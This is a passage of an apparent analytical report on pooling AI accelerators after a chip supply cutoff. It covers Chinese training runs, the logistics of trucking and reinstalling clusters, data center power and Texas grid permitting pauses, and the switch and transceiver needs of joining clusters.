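
- Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.
- *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a stable run on 128 Ascend 910Cs, but this was fine-tuning, a short final stage that adjusts a finished model. It processed at most 840 million tokens, about one forty-thousandth of LongCat-2.0's pretraining.

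Domestic chips were still rarely used for training in early 2026. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* checked the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May and recorded only one notable developer, Zhipu, as using Ascend chips. Many developers don't disclose their hardware, so the true number is probably higher.

### Mixing domestic and foreign chips

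Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, is the Chinese developer most often associated with training on whatever chips it could get. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) describes how Ant trained a model with about 300 billion parameters without top-end GPUs. According to Hugging Face, Ant's methods came close to H800 performance on domestic chips and cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20 percent.

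The saving comes from using cheaper chips, and it doesn't measure how much speed a run loses when different makers' chips work together. Ant seems to have preferred better chips once it could get them. Unemployment Labs found a Hopper pattern in a Ling model that Ant released in August 2026 and a Blackwell pattern in the next Ling model, released in October.

Tests by Chinese researchers suggest why developers avoid mixing chips. The experiment by Meng and colleagues described earlier probably combined two Chinese chips. The paper doesn't name their makers, but their speed and memory match its figures for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Even without mixing, each chip reached only 23 to 34 percent of its peak speed. In tests by Yu and colleagues, even two versions of the same Ascend chip were hard to balance.

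Developers have used different chips for training and for running models. DeepSeek used Chinese chips to run its V4-Pro model but not to train it, according to TechRadar. An earlier DeepSeek model could run on Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day it was released. Serving customers on domestic chips leaves more Nvidia chips free for training.

A developer can also change hardware between stages. The weights of Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, began on Hopper chips, except for a small part that began on Blackwells. Knowing where each part started doesn't establish whether both kinds of chip ever trained the model at the same time.

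### Did pooling make the largest runs bigger?

The table compares some of the largest Chinese runs for which there is a chip count or a reasonable estimate.

| Model | Release | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 8,192 Ascends | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells (estimate) | 1–3 × 10²⁵ |
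| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 Blackwells (estimate) | 1–4 × 10²⁵ |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | Over 50,000 domestic chips | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

The Blackwell counts are Unemployment Labs' best estimates, based on each model's size and training data. The estimates assume the developer trained on the kind of chip that produced the starting weights, at 35 percent utilization for two to three months. The FLOP figures for those two models use the same assumptions, and their range covers both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

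US officials have separately accused both companies of using Blackwell chips. One official told Reuters that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The patterns in the weights can't show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them.

All of these runs are small compared with China's stock of AI chips. Three thousand Blackwells equal 7,500 H100e, less than 1 percent of the million or so that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Even Unemployment Labs' upper estimate for Kimi K3, 8,000 Blackwells, is 2 percent. Alibaba's Zhangbei site alone could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half months at 35 percent utilization, at least seven times as much as any run in the table. So Chinese developers could have trained much larger models without linking any sites, but they would have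 needed the money to rent another company's chips and an owner willing to stop the work already running on them.

The table leaves out models whose developers publish neither weights nor hardware details. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and either could have trained a larger model without outsiders knowing.

Chinese developers stayed competitive with so little computing power partly by making their models more efficient. LongCat-2.0, a sparse model, uses 3 percent of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on some coding tests and trailed it on several others. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many such innovations. That is plausible but hard to prove, since American developers with far more chips also build sparse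 models.

Better chips explain much of the growth in Chinese developers' training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and probably trained V4-Pro on about the same number of Blackwells, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H800. A full cutoff would have prevented that upgrade.

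## Engineering records on moving accelerators between data centers

If two sites have no fast link, a developer can still combine their chips by trucking them to a single site. The drive takes a few days at most, but the rest of the move takes much longer because crews have to shut down the old cluster without breaking other services, install the chips in a hall that can power and cool them, and wire them into a working cluster.

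### The steps of a move

1. **Drain the work.** Operators send customers' requests to other sites, save the state of any training run and stop it. They can't clear a large training job a few servers at a time, because such jobs often span thousands of servers and are very sensitive to interruptions, as Meta (2024) explains. Staff also have to erase or secure the drives, which may hold customer data or model weights.
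2. **Disconnect.** Crews unplug the power and network cables, and drain the coolant from liquid-cooled racks. Some halls make this awkward. At Twitter's data center in Sacramento, the power cables and earthquake-bracing rods were under floor panels that contractors would normally lift with suction cups, according to an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk quoted by Gruber (2023).
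3. **Pack.** Nvidia ships its eight-GPU H100 servers one to a pallet, at about 190 kilograms each with packaging.
4. **Ship.** The receiving site needs a loading dock or a lift, a secure room for unpacking, and a clear path to the hall, according to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*.
5. **Install.** Crews bolt the racks to the floor and raise each server into place with a special lift, starting at the bottom of the rack. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* also tells owners to check that the floors can bear the load all the way from the dock to the rack's final position.
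6. **Recable.** Nvidia limits the InfiniBand network cables in its H100 design to 50 meters, so crews can't scatter the racks wherever there happens to be a gap.
7. **Test.** Technicians look for damaged parts and bad connections. On liquid-cooled racks they also have to refill the coolant, let out trapped air, and check for leaks.
8. **Rejoin.** Operators load the software and the current model weights, and the chips start work on the larger run.

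Redirecting a delivery is easier than moving a running cluster, because nobody has to drain, disconnect or shut down working machines. Chips that owners have bought but not yet installed would therefore be the easiest to gather after a cutoff. By the earlier estimates, these chips amounted to four to eight million H100e at the end of 2025.

### Which halls can take which chips

The table compares Nvidia's H100 server with its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The H100 figures come from Nvidia and the GB200 figures from the server maker HPE.

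| Unit | Computing power (H100e) | Power | Weight | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW | 130 kg | Air |
| Rack of four H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | 680 kg | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 180 | 132 kW, with peaks of about 192 kW | 1,470 kg with coolant | 115 kW by liquid, 17 kW by air |

**H100 servers** are fairly easy to place. A full rack of four needs 41 kilowatts of cooling and about 180 cubic meters of air a minute. If a hall can't cool that much, operators can put one or two servers in each rack instead, which takes more floor space. The power requirements can be harder to meet. A server stops if it loses three of its power supplies, and Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* calls for at least three power sources that can each carry half the peak load.

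Each server is also self-contained, with the fast links between its eight GPUs inside the case. The board that holds the GPUs weighs only 24 kilograms, according to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, so in principle crews could move just the boards and leave the rest of each server behind. But they would need matching servers with empty slots at the destination, and few sites would have those during a chip shortage.

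All the parts of a GB200 rack have to go to the new site together. Nvidia's *Hardware* lists 18 processor trays and nine switch trays, which are joined by a backplane of copper cables and share coolant pipes and a power bar. Crews could remove the trays for the journey, but the chips would lose their fast connections if the rest of the rack were left behind.

Its power and weight also rule out many halls. It draws more than three times as much power as a full H100 rack and puts about 2.3 tonnes on each square meter of floor, compared with 0.9 for the H100 rack. The hall has to supply liquid cooling and remove another 17 kilowatts of heat by air, nearly as much as two H100 servers produce. HPE's standard coolant unit serves up to eight racks. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* budgets 1.2 megawatts for a group of eight racks. The newer GB300 is similar, drawing 135 kilowatts per rack and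 releasing 90 percent of its heat to liquid, according to Lenovo.

Owners can put these racks in an air-cooled hall if they add equipment that transfers heat from the liquid to the room's air. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) lists such units with capacities of 180 and 240 kilowatts for buildings without a cooling tower or water supply. The larger unit could handle the heat from the liquid-cooled parts of two GB200 racks, with little capacity to spare.

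Meta spreads 72 Blackwells over two racks in its older buildings and puts four cooling racks beside them. The six racks average about 23 kilowatts each, which is less than a full H100 rack draws. The retrofit takes three times the floor space but doesn't need new pipes through the building. The room's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat.

**A Google TPU pod** is larger than either. Its 64-chip racks can work together at the new site only if the optical switches that join them, or matching ones, are there too. A pod of 8,960 TPU v5p chips fills 140 racks and equals about 4,150 H100e.

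Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an average of about 1,009 H100e per megawatt for Google's TPUs from v5 onward. At that ratio, a v5p rack would draw about 30 kilowatts, though the true figure is probably higher because the average includes newer, more efficient chips. Google's own data centers would be the natural destination for a v5p pod because they already run the same racks and software.

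### Moves on record

Companies rarely describe large moves in detail. Two accounts give some useful numbers, though neither is about moving a working AI cluster.

Meta had to move thousands of racks to clear five data centers for its 129,000 H100s, while the buildings served live traffic and without users noticing an outage, according to Meta vice president Yee Jiun Song. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, quotes him saying that Meta redesigned its loading docks and developed crateless packaging to speed up shipping of the racks, which weighed about 450 kilograms each.

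Meta does not say how long the move alone took. It reports that clearing the buildings, rewiring them and installing the H100s took a "matter of months" altogether, which is encouraging for a developer that wants to refill its own data halls.

Meta has also tested motorized carts that move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. A GB200 rack full of coolant would weigh just under that limit.

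Twitter's move out of Sacramento in December 2022 was much less careful. The manager responsible had estimated that moving the servers safely to Portland, Oregon, would take six to nine months, according to Asia Business Daily. Futurism's *Elon Musk Moved Twitter Servers Himself* recounts that Musk instead brought relatives, employees from his other companies and a moving company, and that they moved more than 700 "servers" in three days. They didn't erase the personal data on them first.

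The 700 were probably whole racks, since the machines in Isaacson's account were fixed to the floor. Twitter had about 5,200 racks of 30 computers each in the hall, according to Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally*. If the 700 were racks, the crew moved about 13 percent of the total, at more than 230 a day.

Software problems caused more trouble than moving the servers. Twitter closed its Sacramento site on December 24, and a system for handling illegal and harmful content broke, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Twitter closed its Sacramento data center on Christmas Eve*. Days later, a Twitter outage lasting several hours affected more than 10,000 American users. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that people familiar with Twitter's systems thought the site could have reduced the outage's impact by serving as a backup. According to Fortune (2023), Musk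 later called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" because many functions turned out to depend on the site.

A training cluster has fewer such dependencies than a social network, but chips that serve customers may have many. The six to nine months in the original plan may therefore be about right for a cluster that runs many other companies' services, but far too long for one that runs a single developer's experiments.

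### Moving 100,000 H100s

Suppose a developer wants to add 100,000 H100s from elsewhere to its largest site. They come in 12,500 servers, which draw:

12,500 × 10.2 kW ≈ 128 MW

In Nvidia's design for 127 servers, the servers produce about 90 percent of the heat, and switches, storage and management computers produce the rest. At the same proportions, the total would be about 142 megawatts. The building's cooling adds to that, and the site needs a grid connection large enough for all of it.

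The developer needs 3,125 racks at four servers per rack, or 6,250 at two. In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood describes the lower density at Meta, with 3,072 servers in 1,536 racks. Nvidia's design adds two racks of switches and other equipment for every 32 servers, or about 780 more racks here. The developer could bring the old cluster's switches, but the larger network may need more switches than the two clusters had separately.

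Trucking is unlikely to delay the move. If a standard American trailer carries 26 pallets in a single layer, the boxed servers would fill 481 trailers, or about 20 a day for 24 days, and each load would weigh only about five tonnes. If crews left the servers in racks of four and fitted 26 racks into each trailer, they would need only 121 trailers.

The same computing power in GB200s would take even less hauling. It would fill 556 racks, which draw 73 megawatts. If a trailer can carry 20 tonnes, it holds 13 racks, so 43 trailers could move them all. The obstacle for these racks is finding data halls with liquid cooling.

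Installation takes longer. There are several records from which to estimate it:

- xAI added the second 100,000 GPUs to Colossus in 92 days, by its own account. That is about 136 servers a day, with new chips and a good deal of construction work.
- CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to "within weeks" during 2025.
- Epoch AI assumes that new chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation, with about one quarter as the typical delay. That includes time before the servers reach the data center.
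- Nvidia (2023) advertises that its H100 system "deploys in weeks." This is a marketing claim about a system of roughly 1,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number in this example.

Dismantling the old cluster should be quicker. At the Twitter crew's pace, 6,250 racks would take 27 days, and a more careful crew could match that pace with more people.

These records suggest that the whole move would take about three months if the new hall were ready. Every chip would be idle for about 90 days if the developer switched everything off at the start and restarted nothing until the last server was in place. Reducing that to 30 days per chip seems achievable if the developer moves the servers in batches and switches off each batch only when the new hall can take it, although no published move confirms that figure.

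A 90-day outage loses 216 million H100-hours, almost as much as the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training run. At 30 percent utilization, the lost hours amount to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 30-day outage loses a third as much.

Some chips may never return to service. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays equal to at least 2 percent of those in use, and after a cutoff the spares would have to come from the pool. In this example, about 2,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would be set aside as spares.

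### How long the larger run has to last

The moved chips make up for the lost computing once they have worked on the larger run for as many days as they were out of service, so a 90-day outage takes 90 days to make up. The loss grows if the receiving cluster also has to stop while crews connect the new chips. A cluster of 200,000 H100s that stops for a week loses 1.4 million chip-days, which 100,000 added chips need another two weeks to make up.

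This calculation compares the move with leaving the chips where they are. A developer may also be able to link the two sites, in which case the chips start contributing at once but somewhat less efficiently. With two equal sites, the time after which moving overtakes linking is:

**days of joint work needed = days out of service × (gain from linking − 1) ÷ (2 − gain from linking)**

The formula assumes that one site keeps training throughout the move, and that the combined cluster then does exactly twice its work.

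| Gain from linking | Chips out for 30 days | Chips out for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92, as in Nvidia's test over 1,000 km | 345 days | 1,035 days |
| 1.67, if exchanges add 20% to each update | 60 days | 180 days |
| 1.25, with a poor link | 10 days | 30 days |

If a link can work as well as Nvidia's, moving the chips is almost never worthwhile, because the run would have to last a year or more for the move to come out ahead. With a poor link, moving takes only weeks to come out ahead. The table assumes the link is ready on the first day. If building the link takes as long as moving the chips, moving is better from the start.

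Trucking therefore makes the most sense for small clusters. With DiLoCo, a site needs roughly 300 to 500 H100s to hold one copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model, so a smaller cluster can't contribute its own copy. Moving a small cluster is also cheap, because 1,000 H100s fit in five trailers and a large site can add them without much new power.

### Gathering chips for inspection

Governments might also move chips because inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than thousands of small ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out steps countries could take to prepare for such an arrangement. They would locate AI chips, including those in undisclosed data centers, begin tracking them, and share the locations of large sites.

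The preparatory steps would produce the inventory that anyone planning a large relocation needs first, but they don't include an estimate of how long moving the chips would take or what it would cost. The steps also include research on built-in mechanisms that could verify where a chip is and whether it is training a model or running one. If these mechanisms worked reliably, inspectors could monitor many chips without moving them.

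A million H100s from small clusters would fill about 4,800 trailers, and their servers would need nearly 1.3 gigawatts at the monitored sites. But inspection doesn't require the chips to work together, so crews could skip installing the fast network between them. If the agreement only required the chips to stay off, they could be stored in a guarded warehouse without power or cooling.

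## Power and site records

No data center running in early November 2026 had enough power for a million H100s. Several due by 2028 will have enough, and a cutoff would leave some of them short of chips. Whether pooled chips could use that power depends on how soon each site can switch it on and which chips its halls can cool.

### How much power a pool needs

The servers for a million H100s need about 1.28 gigawatts, at 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Adding 10 percent for cooling and losses gives a minimum of 1.4 gigawatts. The actual figure would be higher, because switches and other supporting equipment bring the total to 1.42 gigawatts before any cooling. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak draw is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The grid or a power plant would then have to supply 1.7 to 2.0 gigawatts.

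On November 6, Epoch AI put the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, then the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which had led in September, had 946 megawatts, and the Stargate site in Abilene had 824. Colossus 2 has grown since. If all of its 1.48 million H100e at the end of November were GB200s, they would need 1.1 to 1.2 gigawatts, which is still less than a million H100s would need. Epoch's estimates are rough enough that one of these sites might just have enough power for a million H100s, but its own chips are already using that power.

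Newer chips need much less power for the same computing:

| Chips | Power per H100e | Power for a million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chips at New Carlisle | about 1.3 kW | 1.3 GW |
| H100 servers | 1.28 kW | 1.28 GW |
| Google's TPUs, v5 onward | about 1.0 kW | 1.0 GW |
| Average of the five largest sites | 0.91 kW | 0.91 GW |
| GB200 racks | 0.73 kW | 0.73 GW |

The New Carlisle figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts, assuming the 1.1 gigawatts includes cooling.

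Older chips therefore need the most power for the same computing capacity. A gigawatt can run 784,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in H100 servers or 1.36 million in GB200 racks. The A100 is even less efficient in a training run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, where it adds only 0.16 H100e. To match a GB200's efficiency in that run, an A100 and its share of the server would have to draw less than 120 watts, but the chip alone draws several times that.

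A developer whose largest site is full could get more computing from the same power by replacing H100s there with GB200s from smaller sites. For example, 200,000 H100s draw 255 megawatts. The same power would run GB200s equivalent to 348,000 H100s, or 74 percent more computing, if the hall could cool the new racks. The H100s could move to the smaller sites and serve customers there.

### Sites with power but no chips

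Companies build halls and arrange power for chips they expect to buy. If those chips never arrive, the space and power are free for chips from elsewhere, so a cutoff could make it easier to find a place for a large pool. Epoch AI lists these as the largest sites under construction or expansion:

| Site | Company | Computing equipment when complete | Due | H100s it could power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
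| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 1.6 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 1.4 million |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 1.2 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 1.2 million |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 1.1 million |

All five sites could power a million H100s once complete, if nothing else ran there. But only Colossus 2 is due to be finished before 2028, and its power would rise by only 585 megawatts from its early November level, enough for about 410,000 H100s. Most of this power would come too late to help in a one-year cutoff.

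Chips that companies have bought but not yet installed would also take some of the new space. A backlog as large as the one at the end of 2025, four to eight million H100e, would need 3.6 to 7.3 gigawatts at 0.91 kilowatts per H100e. A developer could send its share of the backlog straight to its largest site, which would use the power there better than moving in old H100s.

Many of the new halls will also be poorly suited to old chips. Because GB200 racks release most of their heat to liquid, a hall designed for a gigawatt of them needs air cooling for only about 130 megawatts, which is enough for 100,000 H100s. The owner would have to install several times as much air cooling to fill the hall with H100s. GB200s from other sites would suit the hall, but many are probably in large clusters already.

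A lot of power is on the way, though. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a count by Modo Energy, an energy research company, of about 25 gigawatts of data center projects under construction in Texas alone. That would be enough to power 13 to 15 million H100s, although not all of the projects are for AI and some may be years from completion. Even a tenth of it, in one place, would power a million H100s. Modo's head of US research, Brandt Vermillion, thinks that if Texas restricts only projects without permits, developers there should worry more about getting enough chips.

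The argument that a cutoff frees up power is therefore right about the total, but it is much stronger for a cutoff of two or three years than for a one-year cutoff. It also depends on owners finishing their buildings. A company with no chips to install has less reason to keep paying for construction, so a developer or government that wanted the space might have to pay instead.

### How long new sites take

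A developer could also start a new site after the cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary large data center takes one to two years from planning to operation, a very large one takes one to three, and a very large power plant takes two to three. The power plant estimate is optimistic, since the largest American plants have taken two to six years. xAI built Colossus much faster, but the finished site needed only about 300 megawatts, a sixth of what a million H100s would draw.

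Some very large projects have kept to their schedules. Epoch AI reported that Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Multiplied by Epoch's factor of 1.4, the 824 megawatts of computing equipment there in November would imply a total of about 1.15 gigawatts. The expected completion of Meta's Hyperion has moved earlier, from late 2029 or 2030 in Epoch's earlier analysis to 2028 in the November list.

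Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections in August, about 90 percent of them for data centers. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Many requests may be speculative or duplicates, because developers can apply at several sites and build at one.

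ERCOT used to study each project separately, but more than 1,800 requests overwhelmed that process. It now plans to study projects in batches, and the first, Batch Zero, contains 250 to 300 projects that would use about 200 gigawatts (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

The Batch Zero study is meant to determine how much power the transmission lines can deliver to each project and which lines need upgrades. The version ERCOT proposed in the spring would allocate capacity year by year from 2028 to 2032, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*. If that schedule holds, a project in the study could finish a hall in 2027 and still have no firm grid supply.

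Developers can avoid the wait by building sites with their own power plants and no grid connection, which generally fall outside ERCOT's process. Large customers can also connect sooner by letting ERCOT cut their power when local lines are overloaded. Such cuts could be less disruptive to a training run that uses Google's Decoupled DiLoCo than to a conventional one.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects' use of power, water and public money. In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT counted 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that lacked only permission to switch on. They were due to start operating later in 2026 and would together draw 6.6 gigawatts when they reached full size about five years later.

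These 17 sites are the closest real example of places that have power and could be waiting for chips. If their demand grew evenly, they would draw about 1.3 gigawatts in the first year, enough for roughly 700,000 H100s across all 17. A developer that had planned to move chips into them in August would still have been waiting in early December.

ERCOT told regulators that medium-sized projects, generally those between 25 and 75 megawatts, could keep connecting through their local utilities during the pause. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) had earlier advised developers that the pause covered data centers of every size. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 medium-sized projects, totaling almost 8.8 gigawatts. They average 56 megawatts each, enough to power about 30,000 H100s.

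Abbott added a second pause on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency handles permits for air pollution and for stormwater at construction sites. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the agency resumed work by November 16, less than two weeks after Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa.

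Environmental permits don't give a site access to the grid, so Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* goes too far in describing the resumption of permits as the end of the whole freeze. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* separates permits from grid access and notes that ERCOT had only finished gathering information on community impacts.

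As of December 3, ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the results to the state's utility regulators on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95 percent of the projects had responded. Finishing the audit would remove the formal reason for the pause, but ERCOT has already said that it will miss the April 2027 date for the Batch Zero study, and it hasn't set a new one.

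Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes new rules. Mesa notes that laws passed in the spring session generally wouldn't take effect until September 2027. If her moratorium covers only new permits, it would not affect running sites or projects that already have permits. But it would stop a developer from starting a new site for pooled chips, or delay the site for most of a one-year cutoff. New York has imposed a one-year ban on new data centers above 50 megawatts.

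The audit collects each project's answers about its power supply, cooling and owners, so it could be useful to anyone looking for places to put pooled chips. Few of the answers are likely to become public. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and by December 3 six had said they were open to it. A state or federal government might be able to see more of the answers than an outside developer could.

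Some developers are avoiding the grid altogether. One of the first air permits after the environmental pause was for a gas plant at SpaceX's proposed data center in South Texas. Its 35 turbines would produce about 750 megawatts, enough to power and cool roughly 380,000 to 440,000 H100s if every turbine runs. The plant still has to be built, so it would help only in a long cutoff.

### One large site or several linked ones

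Linking existing sites needs almost no new power. Pooling the accelerators at a single site gives a developer a faster network, but only if that site has enough power for all of them. The table shows this power limit for H100s.

| Pool | Computing equipment | Total with cooling | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 0.28 GW | 0.34–0.40 GW | An average one of the 17 Texas projects at full size |
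| 700,000 H100s | 1.0 GW | 1.2–1.4 GW | The largest site in early November, if emptied |
| 1 million H100s | 1.4 GW | 1.7–2.0 GW | Any of the five largest planned sites when complete |
| 1.6 million H100s | 2.3 GW | 2.7–3.2 GW | Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 |

In late 2026, power supply favors linking sites once a cluster reaches about one gigawatt of computing equipment. That is 700,000 H100s or, at Nvidia's budget of 150 kilowatts per rack, 1.2 million H100e in GB200s. By 2028 the threshold rises to about 2.3 gigawatts, or 2.7 million H100e in GB200s. For a developer without access to one of the largest sites, the threshold is much lower. It would be around 200,000 to 300,000 H100s at a typical site of 300 or 400 megawatts, including any already there.

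The larger pools considered earlier would need far more power than one site could supply. Google's estimated nine million H100e would need about nine gigawatts, and even half of them would need twice the power that Fairwater Wisconsin will have when complete. A US pool of 18.5 million H100e would draw about 17 gigawatts at the average power per H100e of today's largest sites. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, assuming more efficient future chips, and even that is over three times the power of the largest planned site.

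## Market data on switches, optical transceivers and network cards

A developer with enough chips and power could still lack the parts to connect the chips. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for cloud and optics companies, warned that AI chips "literally could just sit there" without optical transceivers (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*). He was arguing against a possible US ban on Chinese transceivers while companies were building new clusters as fast as they could. Pooling existing chips takes far fewer parts than building new clusters, and the number depends mostly on how much traffic must pass between the pooled clusters.

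### The layers of a cluster network

Data leaves an accelerator through a **network card**, and in recent AI servers each accelerator usually has its own. The card connects to a **leaf switch**, which serves a few dozen nearby accelerators. **Spine switches** connect the leaf switches into a cluster, and **core switches** connect several clusters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes all three layers in Meta's buildings.

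Copper cables usually carry the data within a rack and optical fiber carries it between racks. Each fiber link needs a transceiver at both ends. The transceiver contains a laser, a detector for incoming light, and a signal processor that cleans up the electrical signal, according to Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*.

A network has full bandwidth if every layer can carry all the traffic that the accelerators can generate. The switch counts below apply only to GPU clusters, because each chip in a Google TPU pod connects directly to its neighbors in a grid called a torus.

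### Joining 32 clusters into one

A cluster of 2,048 accelerators built from 64-port switches needs 64 leaf switches, because each leaf switch uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the spine. The 2,048 links to the spine fill another 32 switches, bringing the total to 96. Thirty-two separate clusters of this size therefore need 3,072 switches.

The spine switches have no free ports, because all 64 face the leaf switches. To join the clusters at full bandwidth, half of those ports have to face upward, so the developer needs twice as many spine switches, plus a new core layer:

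2,048 leaf + 2,048 spine + 1,024 core = 5,120 switches

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for the size of a network with three layers of switches. If each switch has k ports, the network can connect k³/4 accelerators and needs 5k²/4 switches. With 64-port switches, that comes to 65,536 accelerators and 5,120 switches.

Each layer has one link per accelerator, so the third layer adds 65,536 links, or about 131,000 transceivers if all of them are optical. These needs shrink in proportion if the links between clusters carry less than full bandwidth:

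| Bandwidth between clusters | Extra switches | Extra links | Extra transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,048 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| 1/2.8, Meta's later network | about 730 | 23,400 | 46,800 |
| 1/7, Meta's Llama 3 network | about 290 | 9,400 | 18,700 |
| 1/10 | about 205 | 6,600 | 13,100 |

Rounding up to whole switches in each cluster adds up to about 25 to the lower switch counts.

A tenth of full bandwidth between clusters would be enough to train a model the size of the largest Llama 3. Each cluster could hold 16 copies of the model and add up their gradients internally. At each update, it would then send the other clusters about 25 terabits, twice the size of the 13-terabit gradient. With 400-gigabit network cards, a tenth of full bandwidth is 82 terabits per second per cluster, so the exchange takes 0.3 seconds. An update with a batch of 64 million tokens would take about six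 seconds on all 65,536 H100s, so the exchange adds 5 percent even if the chips do no other work during it. Methods that synchronize less often would need even less bandwidth.

### Two ways to save switches

Si and colleagues explain that Meta connects the top switches of its buildings directly, without a core layer. In the example, direct links at a tenth of full bandwidth would take about 100 extra switches and 6,600 transceivers, half as many as with a core layer. Direct links suit gradient exchanges, in which each cluster can pass data to fixed neighbors, but they are worse for traffic that may go between any two accelerators.

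The other way is to split the network into parallel planes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. An 800-gigabit network card acts as eight 100-gigabit cards, each on its own plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits then has 512 ports at 100 gigabits, so two layers of switches can connect 131,072 accelerators.

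*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) counts 3,072 switches for an eight-plane network with 65,536 cards. The 32 separate clusters together already have the same number, so in principle crews could join them at full bandwidth by rewiring the existing switches, without a core layer.

Few older clusters could do this. The network cards have to spread each transfer over all the planes and accept data that arrives out of order. Araujo and colleagues built their software for Nvidia's ConnectX-8 and for recent AMD and Broadcom cards. H200 servers use the older ConnectX-7, which can split into at most four ports. A developer would have to replace the cards or adapt the software, and then recable every cluster while its chips stood idle. The design is more useful for clusters of recent Blackwells, and some of those clusters already have it.

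### Who makes the parts

| Part | Leading makers | If TSMC stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia | New supply would probably stop |
| Network cards | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | New supply would probably stop |
| Signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell | New supply would probably stop |
| Lasers | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent | Much of the production could continue |
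| Finished transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Assembly could continue until signal processors ran out |

American companies lead in designing switch chips and signal processors, according to Yole Group, a market research company. There is less evidence on where these chips are made. Since networking chips use the same kind of wafers as AI chips, a stoppage at TSMC would probably halt production of most new switch chips too. This is inferred from TSMC's overall share of advanced chipmaking rather than from a count of switch chips by factory.

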